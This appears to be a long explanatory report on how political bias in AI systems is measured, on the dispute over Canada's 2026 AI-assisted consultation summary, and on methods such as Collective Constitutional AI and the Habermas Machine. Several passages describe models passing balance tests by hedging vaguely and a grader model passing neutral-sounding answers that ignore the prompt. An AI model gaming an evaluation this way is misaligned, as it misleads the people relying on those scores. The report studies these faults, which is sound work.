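The two best-known company tests use prompts from opposing political perspectives. For Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), the company wrote 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, mostly from US politics. Both prompts in a pair ask for the same kind of help, such as a persuasive essay or a funny story, but from opposite sides. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the responses on three things:

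- even-handedness, or whether both requests got equally deep and helpful responses
- whether the responses acknowledged opposing views
- whether the model refused

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, followed by Grok 4 (96%), Claude Opus 4.1 (95%), Claude Sonnet 4.5 (94%), GPT-5 (89%) and Llama 4 (66%). Anthropic treats the top four as about equal.

Anthropic was using its own model to grade its own products, so it checked the grades against others. GPT-5 agreed with Sonnet 4.5 on even-handedness for 92% of the pairs in a smaller sample, while human raters in a similar exercise agreed with each other 85% of the time. But models can agree without being right. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one response sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the prompt had asked. Anthropic has reported on political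 bias with each new model since February 2025, and a June 2026 system card, the safety report that accompanies a model, still had a section on it.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions, with five versions of a question on each of 100 topics, ranging from emotionally charged liberal through neutral to emotionally charged conservative. GPT-5 thinking graded the responses from 0 to 1 on five kinds of bias: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, giving political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more than another, and refusing without good reason. The scores were low. The worst was 0.138, from the older model o3, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Even OpenAI's own reference answers didn't score a perfect zero. Charged liberal questions led to more biased responses than charged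 conservative ones did.

OpenAI also estimates that under 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. The total includes responses that have nothing to do with politics, such as recipes and code. If one response in a thousand were about politics, 0.01% of all responses would equal a tenth of the political ones.

Phan and colleagues later ran both Anthropic's test and their own on newer models. Their test pairs 50 topics, such as gun control with Second Amendment rights, and asks the model for arguments for and against each. "Sentiment consistency" measures how similar the tone and framing are across a pair, and "helpfulness consistency" measures how fully the model responds.

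| Model | Anthropic's even-handedness | Sentiment consistency | Helpfulness consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91% | 40.5% | 72.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 90% | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 82% | 33.2% | 78.8% |
| Grok 4.3 | 53% | 25.2% | 71.5% |

The first two measures rank these models in the same order of even-handedness. But seeing only the 90% for GPT-5.5 would give a reader a very different impression from seeing only the 38%. Neither figure shows which side the model favours.

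The table includes a helpfulness column because a model can look balanced by being vague. If it hedges on every topic, its tone will be the same for both sides. When Phan and colleagues added Anthropic's published instructions on even-handedness to Claude models, sentiment consistency rose and helpfulness fell by about the same amount. A consultation summary could also pass a swap test by being vague, for example by reporting only that "participants expressed a range of views".

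All three tests score answers that a model writes itself. In a summary, the participants supply the arguments, and a checker can see whether the model reported them. A model might write a weak essay against assisted dying but summarise opponents' statements well, or the reverse, so a department can't rely on these scores to choose a summariser.

### Are the two sides comparable?

Opposed positions rarely match point for point, so a difference in how a summary treats them might come from a difference in their content. In the assisted dying example, the six unconditional supporters share one reason and the five opponents have two, so a fair summary may well need more words for the opponents.

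OpenAI's questions show how hard it is to write a matched pair. On the US border, the mildly liberal question asks why conservatives oppose immigrants, while the mildly conservative one asks about the costs of an open border. Even an impartial writer would answer them differently, because the first is about the other side's motives and the second is about a policy's effects. Charged liberal questions had more effect than charged conservative ones, perhaps because the models lean left, or perhaps because the liberal questions were more charged.

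Using many pairs helps only if the differences in content are random. If one side's positions tend to have more research behind them, for example, the gap will remain however many pairs there are.

Steen and Markert showed that measures of gender bias can mislead when articles about men and women cover different topics. They built two simple programs to summarise news. One kept more sentences from sports articles than from family articles, regardless of gender. The other deliberately picked sentences about men in sports articles and about women in family articles. On one news collection, the usual method of counting gendered words gave the deliberately sexist program a bias score of 0.02 and the other 0.26, because sports articles mention more men. Even after the researchers adjusted for the mix of men and women in the articles, the sexist program still appeared less biased, scoring 0.10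 against 0.14.

This objection is strong against tests that use paired topics, but it barely applies to tests that keep the content identical. If the same statement gets less space when it is attributed to a priest, or the summary changes when the same responses are reordered, unequal arguments can't explain the difference. The objection partly applies to tests that swap which side is the majority. Both versions draw on the same pool of responses, but if opponents write longer and more complicated ones, those may be harder to summarise whether there are 30 opponents or 10. The test would still show that opponents are represented less well, but not why.

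### Is equal treatment neutral?

People also disagree about whether the sides should be treated equally. *WARP* (2026), which evaluates AI-written accounts of what a community thinks, tried instructing a model judge that giving equal weight to a 10% minority and a 70% majority is "MISLEADING, even if well ...". Under Anthropic's test, both sides of a pair should get equal depth. The rules for dividing 120 words conflicted in the same way.

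A swap test avoids much of this dispute because it checks only whether the model applies the same rule to both sides. Someone who wants proportional space and someone who wants equal space can both accept that 30 opponents should get as much space as 30 supporters got. Some people would reject even that. They might think, for instance, that disabled people's views on assisted dying should count for more because the law could affect them most. That is a serious position, but it is a reason for the department to announce a weighting in advance, and a model that quietly adopted its own weighting would still be at fault.

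A model can treat both sides the same and still not be neutral. It might head every summary of the assisted dying consultation "How safe would assisted dying be?" If it alternated the order of the sides, gave them the same space and ignored respondents' names, it would pass every swap test. But most people on both sides would reject the heading, because participants 1 to 6 wrote about choice, and participants 7 to 9 object to taking a life however safe the procedure is. Swap tests compare the model with itself, so they can't detect a framing that never changes. Comparison with human writers might detect it, because the model's heading would stand out if none of the 40 people from either camp made the summary about safety.

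A test that compares two sides also overlooks anyone who belongs to neither. The models that Huang and colleagues tested underrepresented centrist news articles, which a model could do while treating left and right identically. Similarly, a department that compares only support with opposition could miss the loss of Participant 12's view, the only conditional one. Phan and colleagues, discussing training models towards the middle, point out that the midpoint between two sides isn't necessarily a view that most people share.

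### Publishing more than one summary

Zhou and Tan doubt that there is a single ideal summary to aim for. If they are right, a department can sometimes publish several versions instead of looking for a neutral one. This is easiest with the order of views. The department can toss a coin for each consultation to decide which side comes first, or send half the officials a version that opens with supporters and the other half one that opens with opponents. Either method removes any lean in the order without having to test 40 summaries.

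Grouping and naming are harder to randomise, because officials need to discuss the same categories. If the two camps can't agree on the categories, each could have its own summary of its position. Separate summaries need as much checking as a single one. When Deas and McKeown tested models on writing separate sentences for the left and the right, all the models made fidelity errors, and the position, length and emotive wording of the texts may also have affected the results.

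Writing several summaries makes most sense when the participants object to the framing itself, as the countries at the Berlin climate meeting did, and when the readers have time for more than one. It makes less sense for a minister who will read only one page, because someone then has to choose which summary the minister reads. One summary for each camp would also leave participant 12 without one, so the department would need a third for people outside both camps. All the summaries have to agree on whatever the statements make clear. The supporters' and opponents' summaries can have different headings, but both must report that participant 12 would accept assisted dying once the government has funded hospice care.

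## What did the dispute over Canada's AI consultation summary turn on?

In February 2026, Canada's government published a public consultation summary that it had written with the help of language models. It also published the submissions, so critics could compare the summary with them. The dispute was mostly about views the summary left out or softened, and about agreement it reported where critics saw division.

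The Government of Canada (2025) launched the consultation on 26 September 2025 and took responses from 1 to 31 October. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), the department in charge, asked 26 questions under eight headings, from research and talent to security. According to ISED's *Engagements on Canada's Next AI Strategy* (2026), more than 11,300 participants gave over 64,600 responses, and a task force of experts wrote 32 reports.

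Even a perfect summary of the responses would have missed the critics who stayed away from the consultation. BetaKit's *Canada's new AI strategy is off to a bad start* reports that more than 150 individuals and organisations signed an open letter asking for more time, a fairer task force and a rewritten survey. The legal scholar Teresa Scassa writes in *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation* that the letter's organisers boycotted the consultation and set up their own.

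### How the department wrote the summary

ISED used a survey tool to pick out keywords, topics and sentiment. It then had four models (Cohere's Command A, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano, Anthropic's Claude Haiku and Google's Gemini Flash) sort the submissions into themes and subthemes. Staff reviewed the work at several stages and aimed to have at least 90% of responses in the right category. Outside researchers suggested using the expert reports to help find "meaningful minority opinions". The final text includes some of the models' output word for word and some in paraphrase.

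The 90% target covers only sorting responses into themes, much like the scores for the UK's Consult tool. Even if a model files a response under the right theme, the view can still be lost when someone condenses the theme into a sentence. ISED also didn't explain how it measured success or which prompts it used, according to BetaKit's *We ran the numbers on Canada's AI consultation*.

ISED described the summary in two ways that are hard to reconcile. It claimed that human reviewers had ensured "comprehensive representation of all perspectives", which would make any missing perspective an error. But it also warned in the conclusion that the summary does not give "a granular view" of the consultation, which would excuse most omissions. Neither statement can serve as a rule for what to include, because neither specifies which positions had to appear.

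### Sorting Geist's complaints

Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, published the best-known criticism within days. It covered the summary of the 32 expert reports, not the summary of the public's responses. Geist gave all the reports to ChatGPT and Perplexity, asked for the main themes and areas of disagreement, and compared the results with the government's version. In *An Illusion of Consensus*, he argued that the government had softened the experts' advice until the experts seemed to agree more than they did.

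| Geist's complaint | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| Experts disagreed about regulation, but the summary presents a consensus | Mostly the source statements |
| The summary softens blunt advice | The source statements, where the wording changes the strength of a view |
| Some experts thought grants did harm, and the summary ignores this | An inclusion rule |
| The summary doesn't admit that Canada's slowness may already be hurting it | An inclusion rule |
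| Experts thought the main problem was putting research to use, but the summary treats every topic as equally important | Emphasis |

The most serious complaint is about regulation. ISED reported "general consensus among participants" that public trust in AI depends on openness, accountability and strong governance, and that certification, independent audits and AI literacy programmes should support it. Geist found that nearly all the experts thought trust was essential but that they disagreed about regulation. Some wanted it quickly, while others warned that broad rules would slow deployment and put Canadian firms at a disadvantage.

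Someone could test ISED's sentence by reading the 32 reports and recording what each recommends. The disagreement Geist found doesn't necessarily refute it, because an expert might oppose broad regulation and still favour independent audits. "General consensus" also has no agreed threshold. But a reader could easily infer that the experts agreed on how to regulate AI, which is false if Geist is right. The word "participants" could also mean the public, the experts or both, because the summary's conclusion covers both groups.

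Scassa called this "a rather convenient consensus" because, without a legal framework, certification and audits amount to little more than self-regulation. She also noticed that the public's demands for regulation were stronger in the body of the document than in its conclusion. Readers can check this from the document alone, without the submissions. In the section on trust, many respondents demand "strict regulation" and penalties for companies that don't comply. The conclusion mentions neither, though it keeps a call for strict liability laws under the topic of security.

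Some experts thought grants shielded firms from market discipline and that the government should buy from those firms instead. The summary lists grants among the proposals but omits this objection. That is an error if a summary must include every distinct position, but if it need only include positions raised by enough experts, someone would first have to count those who raised this one, and Geist says only "some".

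Geist's complaint about speed is partly overstated. The summary mentions outdated IT systems and "risk-averse purchasing behaviours", and it calls for faster procurement and funding. But it presents these as things to improve and never says that delay may already be making Canada less competitive.

The summary also includes the view Geist considered central, reporting that nearly all the experts wanted to bridge the gap between research and the market. He objects that it is only one recommendation among many. The summary has one section for each of the consultation's eight headings, in the same order as the questionnaire, so the equal treatment probably began with whoever designed the questionnaire, before any model processed a response.

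Geist's comparison can't settle these points because he compared one set of model-written summaries with another. He also asked his models for disagreements, while ISED used its models to find common themes, so the results might have differed even if everyone had used the same model. Some of the consensus was apparently real, since even Michael Geist's *Synthesis of Common Themes Across 32 AI Task Force Submissions* (2026), a ChatGPT summary he published, begins with "a striking level of consensus on diagnosis" and describes the disagreements over policy as narrower but important.

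A BetaKit reporter who read all the reports, nearly 350 pages, gave better support for Geist's complaints about disagreement and urgency. *We read every submission from Canada's AI task force* calls the result a "fractured but urgent road map".

### The government's reply

Geist wrote that the government had posted the experts' reports but not the public's responses, but he seems to have been mistaken. Baker McKenzie's *Canada insights from national AI strategy consultation* (2026) dates the summary to 2 February, and the catalogue entry for ISED's dataset of public responses (2026) gives the same date.

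When BetaKit later asked the minister's office how the models' classification had been weighted, a spokesperson pointed to the published summary and data but didn't answer the question. The summary describes people as "divided between optimism for AI's potential and skepticism about its risks" but doesn't give the number on each side.

BetaKit tried to fill that gap by counting keywords. It found language about economic benefits in 35.6% of entries and language about harms in 34.6%. These figures show what people wrote about but not which side they took, since an entry saying "Ethical worries shouldn't hold us back" would count as a mention of harm.

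BetaKit also suggested that productivity, which appeared in 21% of entries, mattered less to the public than its place in the second section of the summary implied. But that place came from the questionnaire, not from a ranking. If journalists studying the document closely mistook the order for a ranking, busy officials might too. One sentence explaining the order would have prevented the misunderstanding.

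### Tracing submissions into the summary

*Participatory provenance as representational auditing for AI-mediated public consultation* (Mahajan, April 2026) examined the public's responses on two of the eight topics. *Participatory provenance* is Mahajan's term for tracing what happens to people's submissions when they are condensed into a summary. The official summaries of the two topics are six sentences each. The one on education summarizes about 2,500 submissions in 104 words.

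The audit has three main steps:

1. A language model converts each submission and each summary sentence into a list of 3,072 numbers that represents its meaning.
2. A program measures how similar each submission is to each of the six sentences.
3. The highest of the six similarities becomes that submission's coverage score.

In symbols, where *eᵢ* is the list of numbers for submission *i* and *sⱼ* is the list for sentence *j*:

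coverage(*i*) = max over *j* of cos(*eᵢ*, *sⱼ*)

If a submission's similarities to the six sentences are 0.31, 0.35, 0.42, 0.48, 0.55 and 0.71, its coverage is 0.71, the highest of the six, so a submission needs to match only one sentence well to have high coverage.

To judge whether the average score was good, Mahajan built a random-participant baseline. He picked six submissions at random, treated them as the summary, and recalculated everyone's coverage, repeating this 2,000 times. In his results, neither official summary beat the baseline, though a carefully written summary should.

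| | Education and skills | Safe AI and public trust |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions analysed | 2,496 | 2,757 |
| Shortfall against the random baseline | 9.1% | 8.0% |
| Submissions counted as excluded | 16.9% | 15.3% |
| Group with the most exclusions | Critics of educational technology, 78.6% | People who distrust oversight, 88.1% |

Mahajan's abstract reports 5,253 respondents, but 2,392 people answered on both topics and were counted twice, so the submissions came from 2,861 people. He also removed responses that a filter identified as French, 71 on one topic and 83 on the other, so the audit can't show how well the summary served people who wrote in French.

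The first version's claim that the official summaries did worse than random has not held up. Its baseline compared six summary sentences with six whole submissions, each of which could combine answers to three questions, and longer texts have more chances to match what other people wrote. In a revised version of the paper, Mahajan compared the summaries with random text of the same length, and the summaries had higher average coverage. Whether that advantage was statistically significant depended on which model converted the text into numbers.

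### Who counts as excluded?

The overall exclusion rates are also less informative than they seem. Mahajan counted a submission as excluded if its score was more than one standard deviation below the average. In any bell-shaped set of scores, about 16% fall below that line, so rates of 16.9% and 15.3% are roughly what the definition alone would produce. If a better summary raised every score by 0.1, the average and the cut-off would also rise by 0.1, and the same submissions would count as excluded.

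But the definition doesn't account for whose submissions fall below the cutoff. Mahajan grouped the submissions by similarity of meaning. Critics of educational technology and people who distrusted oversight had very high exclusion rates, while several other groups had almost no exclusions. The same groups had high exclusion rates when he measured similarity with two other models, and the pattern remained in the revised version.

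Verdicts on individual people are less reliable. Switching to another model changed about 9% to 14% of them. Two unrelated methods that each excluded 16% of people would agree about 73% of the time by chance. The agreement Mahajan found is well above that, but the verdict on any one respondent is still quite uncertain.

People with low coverage on one topic also tended to have low coverage on the other. Of the 2,392 who answered on both, 154 were excluded twice, compared with about 54 expected by chance. Mahajan thinks writing style is part of the reason, and very short responses did score lower. But someone who distrusts AI in schools probably distrusts it elsewhere too, so the overlap could also come from people's opinions.

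### What a low score means

A low coverage score can't prove a fidelity error. In Mahajan's example, a summary turns "AI will destroy the teaching profession" into "concerns about job displacement", which is a fair generalisation but not very similar to the original phrase. He therefore treats low coverage as a reason to investigate, not as proof that the summary excluded someone.

He goes too far in calling low coverage a necessary sign of exclusion. Like BERTScore, his measure could miss a reversed stance, so an opponent of AI in schools might get a high coverage score from a sentence saying that respondents supported it.

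The trust summary shows why someone has to read the submissions. It includes the sentence about strong scepticism and strict regulation, yet 88.1% of the group that distrusted oversight were counted as excluded. The sentence may cover most of them in general terms, or they may have doubted that any regulator could control AI, which is different from wanting stricter rules. To find out, two readers could take 100 submissions from this group, record each person's position, and mark whether the summary reports it, weakens it or leaves it out.

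Mahajan also compared key phrases, but he draws too strong a conclusion from the results. About 77% of the key phrases in the education summary appeared in the submissions, but only 13% of those in the submissions appeared in the summary. He argues that this difference is "inconsistent with good-faith compression", but any short, accurate summary of a large and varied collection will show it. The submissions on education contained 2,272 different key phrases, most of which could not fit into a 104-word summary.

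The revised version better answers the objection that a short summary must leave things out. Mahajan selected passages from some of the submissions, matching the length of the official text, and tested them on other submissions. The passages had higher average coverage than the official text and also did better for the people with the lowest scores. A summary of the same length could therefore have come closer to what people wrote, at least by this measure. However, Mahajan chose the passages to do well on that measure, and a handful of extracts wouldn't show an official how many people held each view.

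Whether the official summaries should have come closer depends on the rule for what they had to include. The audit's rule was in effect that every submission should resemble at least one sentence. ISED never adopted that rule, but it did claim to represent all perspectives. Mahajan describes the critics of educational technology as people who reject AI entirely or question the consultation's basic assumptions. The education summary lists worries such as job losses and "cognitive dependency" without saying that some respondents rejected AI altogether. Judged by ISED's own claim, that omission looks like an error. The summary's general section does mention critics of AI, but this didn't count in the audit, which compared each submission only with the six sentences on its topic.

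The clearest candidate for a fidelity error is a sentence that passed one of the audit's checks. The education summary begins, "The respondents had a clear view", and goes on to recommend digital literacy for everyone and advanced AI training for specialists. GPT-4o-mini classified the sentence as well supported, and the ten submissions closest to it were similar. But ten similar submissions show only that some people held the view. If a whole group of respondents rejected AI, the claim that "the respondents" had one clear view is hard to defend.

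The same model classified another sentence as a reversal. The summary says respondents emphasised critical thinking "over narrow technical training", while the closest submissions proposed replacing AI-focused training with the humanities. The summary weakens their view but doesn't reverse it. Mahajan ran the model five times and reported how often its answers matched, which shows that they were consistent but not that they were correct.

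### The models' part and the officials' part

Mahajan attributes the gaps to "a structural property of neural summarization". Geist suspects the government is responsible, and ends by doubting that it wants to hear what its experts said. The published text isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, because the models' output passed through human reviewers and whoever drafted the report, and both critics examined only the final version.

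Either explanation is possible. Claude Haiku's summary of a European Parliament debate left out most of the opposition even though no official edited it, and human writers also soften unwelcome advice. Finding out what happened here would require ISED to publish its prompts and the models' unedited output. If critics of educational technology are missing from that output, they were lost before anyone drafted the report, and if they are there, someone removed them later. Rerunning the same models with a request for disagreements would show how much the output depended on the instruction to find common themes.

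The two criticisms also concern groups with different political views. Some of the experts in Geist's account wanted Canada to move faster and regulate less, while the people with the lowest coverage in Mahajan's audit distrusted AI. An instruction to look for common themes could explain the loss of both groups' views more easily than a lean towards one side, because it would work against anyone far from the middle.

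## What does this change for methods that build public values into AI?

ISED wrote its summary to inform a government strategy. Some researchers and AI companies collect public views for a different purpose, to decide how models themselves should behave. A summary is often one step on the way:

statements → summary → principle → training or policy

A principle here is an instruction drawn from the summary. A company may train a model to follow the instruction, or a government may write it into a rule. The people who train the model or write the rule rarely need to read the original statements, so a fault left in the summary is hard to find later.

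Suppose an AI company uses the twelve statements to decide how its assistant should talk about assisted dying and, for simplicity, treats the twelve people as a sample of the public. The table traces one fidelity error and one framing choice through the steps of that process.

| Step | Fidelity error | Framing choice |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | "Six people supported assisted dying and six opposed it." | Seven would accept it in some form and five would not, under the heading "How safe would assisted dying be?" |
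| Principle | "Tell users that as many people oppose assisted dying as support it." | "Choose the response that pays most attention to safety." |
| Trained model | Gives users the wrong split | Discusses assisted dying mainly in terms of safeguards |

Participant 12's statement proves the first summary wrong, and correcting the summary also corrects the principle. Nothing in the second summary is false, but a heading about choice would have led to a different principle, and the statements can't show which heading is right.

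Tests of the finished model are unlikely to reveal either problem, because they would measure how well the model follows its principle, and both models could follow theirs perfectly. Turning a summary into a principle can also introduce errors. If a correct summary reports participant 12's condition and someone shortens it to "Most people support assisted dying", the condition is lost. Someone therefore has to check the principle against the statements as well as the summary.

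### From Pol.is votes to a constitution

On Pol.is, participants write short statements and vote to agree, disagree or pass on other people's. Software then groups people who vote alike. In *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis*, Small and colleagues (2023) tested, in pilot experiments with Anthropic's Claude, whether a language model could help moderate these discussions and summarise the results. They thought summarising showed great promise, but warned that a model could invent content or represent participants in a biased way. They also found that the limit on how much text a model could read at once affected the quality of its output.

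The length limit matters much less now. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that the largest models could take in about 1,000 times as much text in 2025 as in 2022. The risk of bias remains. Enríquez and colleagues still call it a "non-trivial demand" to condense thousands of contributions while preserving minority views.

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, used Pol.is to write principles for training a model. For *Collective Constitutional AI*, about 1,000 Americans contributed 1,127 statements about how an AI system should behave and cast 38,252 votes. The team favoured statements with high "group-aware consensus", a score calculated roughly by multiplying together the share of each opinion group that agrees. With two groups, a statement scores 0.38 if 95% of one group and 40% of the other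 agree with it (0.95 × 0.40), and 0.42 if 65% of each group agree.

This works as an inclusion rule that anyone can inspect and recalculate. It also removes most conflicts over values, because a statement that divides the groups scores badly whichever side it takes. "The law should allow assisted dying" and "The law should forbid assisted dying" would probably both fail. A reader of the finished principles might think people agreed about everything, because the rule left out the points they disagreed on.

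The research team then removed duplicates, merged similar statements and rewrote them as instructions for choosing between two possible answers. Anthropic used the resulting list, called a constitution, to train a model. The two kinds of fault could enter during the merging. Suppose one person wrote that AI should never give medical advice and another wrote that it may do so if it also recommends seeing a doctor. Merging these into "Never give medical advice" would misstate the second person's view. "Be careful with medical advice" would be vague enough to fit both, and someone would have to decide whether it belonged under safety or helpfulness.

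The public's constitution shared about half its ideas with Anthropic's. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias across nine social categories than a model trained on Anthropic's, and did about as well on tests of language and maths. Because these test results measure only the model's behaviour, they can't show whether the merged principles kept the contributors' meaning. In 2024 Anthropic added a principle from the public's constitution, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for Claude 3.

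In 2023, OpenAI's similar programme, Democratic Inputs to AI, funded ten teams to design ways for the public to take part in decisions about AI. *Bringing AI participation down to scale* (Moats and Ganguly, 2025) reviewed the programme and found that the teams shared several mostly unspoken assumptions. It suggests that other forms of participation may have to come from outside the tech industry. This criticism applies to the choice of question, which is made before anyone answers. Comparing a summary with its source statements cannot test that choice, because people who would have asked a different question leave no statement to check.

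### The Habermas Machine

In another approach, participants judge the text themselves. The Habermas Machine is a Google DeepMind system named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, and its developers introduced it in *Science* in 2024. They tested it on groups of up to five people, who answered questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16 and did not interact directly. Each question took about 15 minutes:

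1. Everyone writes a short opinion with reasons.
2. One model drafts many possible group statements, for example 32. A second model predicts how each person would rank them, and a voting rule combines the predicted rankings.
3. People rank a few of the best candidates, and the group receives the winner.
4. Everyone writes a critique of the winner. The system uses the critiques to produce revised statements, and people rank those too.
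5. People choose between the first winner and the revised one.

According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), more than 56% of participants preferred the system's statements to those written by human mediators. Tessler and colleagues report that the revised statements won more approval than the first ones, even after accounting for the extra time and effort people had spent. Groups were also less divided at the end than at the start. The simulated election contributed most to the approval, more than the model that wrote the drafts.

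The first statements reflected majority and minority views in proportion to their numbers, but the statements revised after the critique round gave the minority more than its proportional share. Under the rules for dividing 120 words, this is a move from proportional space towards equal space. Either can be fair, but the shift resulted from the critiques and apparently not from a rule set in advance.

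Since then, *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) has looked for a voting rule that guarantees minorities some influence in every possible group and lets them avoid the statements they dislike most. One such rule lets a group block a share of the drafts equal to its share of the people. The five opponents of assisted dying could then block about 13 of 32 drafts. A tool similar in spirit to the Habermas Machine has also shown early promise in improving the notes that users add to misleading posts on X. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) lists the Habermas Machine among projects showing that models can support inclusive dialogue, but names hallucinations, reinforced bias and sycophancy as risks that still need work.

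The developers want to extend the method to much larger groups. For 1,000 residents, they suggest forming 100 virtual tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, then combining the tables' statements ten at a time until one remains. They argue that residents could inspect the statements at every level. This is easier to check than one summary of 1,000 opinions, but a rare view could be lost at more points. If one resident in twelve shares participant 12's view and the seating is random, about 42 tables will have nobody who holds it and another 38 will have only one person who does. Each of those 38 people would need the other nine at their table to accept a statement that mentions hospice care, and the view would then have to be kept in two more rounds.

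### Does approval show common ground?

Flechtner (2026) argues in *The Deliberative Deficit* that the Habermas Machine's results are "underdetermined". Participants may have reasoned their way to common ground, or the system may have found wording that all of them could tolerate, and their approval doesn't show which happened. In the assisted dying example, all twelve participants might approve "The law must respect the dignity of people who are dying". Supporters could take this to mean a right to choose, and opponents could take it to mean protecting life. An official would see 100% approval and still not know whether people wanted the law to change.

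Flechtner proposes a different test, the Deliberative Reason Index. Before and after a discussion, people rate their agreement with a list of considerations, usually 20 to 40, and rank some policies. For each pair of people, the analyst calculates how strongly their ratings correlate, does the same for their rankings, and takes the gap between the two correlations:

DRI = 1 − 2 × average gap

A high score means that people tend to agree on conclusions about as much as they agree on reasons, even if they agree on little. Suppose participants 7 and 10 both oppose the law, but for different reasons. They rank the policies almost identically, with a correlation of 0.9, but barely agree on the considerations, with a correlation of 0.1. Their gap is 0.8 and their score is −0.6.

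The new evidence in Flechtner's paper comes mainly from 1,320 discussions, each between five AI agents, on topics that real citizens' assemblies had debated. In another 660 baseline runs, the agents answered the survey twice with no discussion in between. The agents were as respectful as people and gave reasons about as well, but their initial opinions were only about a third as varied. Even with detailed instructions on how to deliberate, their DRI rose by only 0.029, compared with 0.099 for the human assemblies. This is a good reason not to let models deliberate on the public's behalf. It has little bearing on the Habermas Machine, in which people supply the opinions and judge the results.

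Flechtner also doubts that models can predict how people with different values would rank statements, because general-purpose models give incoherent rankings of their own. But Tessler and colleagues trained their model on people's actual rankings, and it predicted rankings better than a larger general-purpose model did. People also ranked the final candidates themselves, so a poor prediction might have excluded a good statement, but it couldn't have produced their approval of the statements they saw.

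The best reply to Flechtner's criticism starts from Tessler and colleagues' definition of common ground, published several months earlier. They define it as propositions that people accept for the purposes of a conversation, without necessarily believing them deeply. They regard the system's statements as proposals for people to revise or reject. A proposal can become a true description of a group because the group accepts it. If all twelve participants read "The government should fund hospice care" and approve it, they have found a point of agreement, even though only participant 12 had written it. But presenting the same sentence in a consultation summary as what the twelve had said would be a fabrication.

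Agreement on a policy can also be real when people have different reasons for it. Participants 7 and 10 would both vote against the law, and an official would want to know that regardless of their DRI. Flechtner accepts that the index belongs to one tradition of democratic thought and that someone who mainly wants to add up preferences correctly might use another standard.

The reply works for proposals, but it doesn't make approval a good test of a report. It also doesn't solve the problem of vague wording, which Tessler and colleagues expect to get worse in large groups. They warn that optimising for endorsement could produce "short, bland statements that say little of substance", and that it is already hard to tell whether a statement based on 1,000 opinions includes invented ones. Groups became less divided, which is some evidence that people did more than tolerate the wording, but reading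 the same well-written statement could also have moved them closer together.

Approval is better at catching some faults than others:

| Fault | Would approval catch it? |
|---|---|
| The text reverses participant 12's stance | Probably, if they read it closely |
| The text leaves out participant 12's condition | Sometimes, but they may approve of the rest |
| The text gives one participant's reason to another | Only if one of them notices |
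| The text invents a point of agreement | Only if someone dislikes the invented point |
| A heading favours one side | Often, if the other side notices |
| Vague wording conceals a dispute | Rarely, and the vagueness may even raise approval |

Participants are the best judges of their own views, so approval ratings are most useful for catching summaries that reverse a participant's stance. Participants are poor judges of whether a summary accurately reports what other people wrote, especially when they haven't seen it. A low rating for a reversed stance also looks the same as a low rating for an unwelcome heading, so it would help to ask two questions: "Does any sentence misreport what you wrote?" and "Would you have presented the views differently?" The written critiques in the Habermas Machine probably contain answers to both, and researchers could sort them.

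*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* draws a similar lesson from the critics of the Habermas Machine. Participants need to be able to trace how their contributions shaped a text, contest it and change it, as well as endorse it. Someone who traces participant 12's condition from statement to summary can see where it disappeared, which an approval rating can't show.

### Setting the rule before the model writes

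When a model both weighs the opinions and writes the text, nobody can see what rule it used. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* separates the two tasks. The researchers tested their method on 914 films from the review site Rotten Tomatoes, with about 94 short reviews each. On roughly 40% of the films in the collection, critics disagreed openly about at least one aspect. The method has four steps:

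1. A model reads each review and records the critic's verdict on seven aspects, such as plot, script and pacing.
2. A program lists every possible combination of positive and negative verdicts, of which there are 2⁷ = 128, and measures how far each is from every critic's verdicts.
3. It selects the combination with the smallest total distance. If several tie, it averages them.
4. A model turns the selected verdicts into sentences, then into a short summary.

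The same calculation works for the twelve statements if we ask whether each person would accept assisted dying in some form, and whether they would change the law now, before the government has funded hospice care. Participants 1 to 6 answer yes to both questions, 7 to 11 answer no to both, and 12 answers yes to the first and no to the second. A person's distance from a possible result is the number of questions on which they differ from it. The table leaves out "don't accept it, but change the law now" because it contradicts itself, and the method allows users to exclude such combinations.

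| Possible result | Distance for each of 1 to 6 | Distance for each of 7 to 11 | Distance for 12 | Total | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept it and change the law now | 0 | 2 | 1 | 11 | 2 |
| Accept it but don't change the law yet | 1 | 1 | 0 | 11 | 1 |
| Don't accept it or change the law | 2 | 0 | 1 | 13 | 2 |

Minimising the total distance gives a tie between the first two results. Minimising the largest distance instead gives only the second, which is participant 12's position. One person's view out of twelve then becomes the group's view because nobody is very far from it. This rule resembles one that some of the Habermas Machine's developers tried in an earlier system, which considered only the most dissatisfied person. The statements don't show which rule is better, but anyone who objects to the rule used can now name it, propose another and recalculate the result.

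However, a public aggregation rule can be applied correctly and still give a wrong result if the model misreads a participant in the first step. If it records participant 12 as an opponent, for example, all three results have a total of 12, and the average answer on accepting assisted dying falls from a clear yes to two-thirds.

The researchers compared their method with giving all the reviews directly to a model, along with detailed instructions for combining them. GPT-4.1 scored the summaries out of ten for how clearly they expressed disagreement.

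| Model that wrote the summary | Reviews given directly | Verdicts merged first |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.18 | 6.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.25 | 6.79 |
| Qwen3 4B | 6.68 | 6.63 |
| Qwen3 14B | 6.36 | 6.71 |

Merging the verdicts first helped the Llama models a lot but made little difference to the Qwen models. Part of the gain came from avoiding breakdowns in which the Llama models wrote instructions for a computer program instead of a summary. GPT-5 scored 6.66 when it received the reviews directly, but 5.35 with a version of the method that merged the verdicts first and then used the detailed instructions. So the case for explicit rules can't be that they improve summaries by the strongest models.

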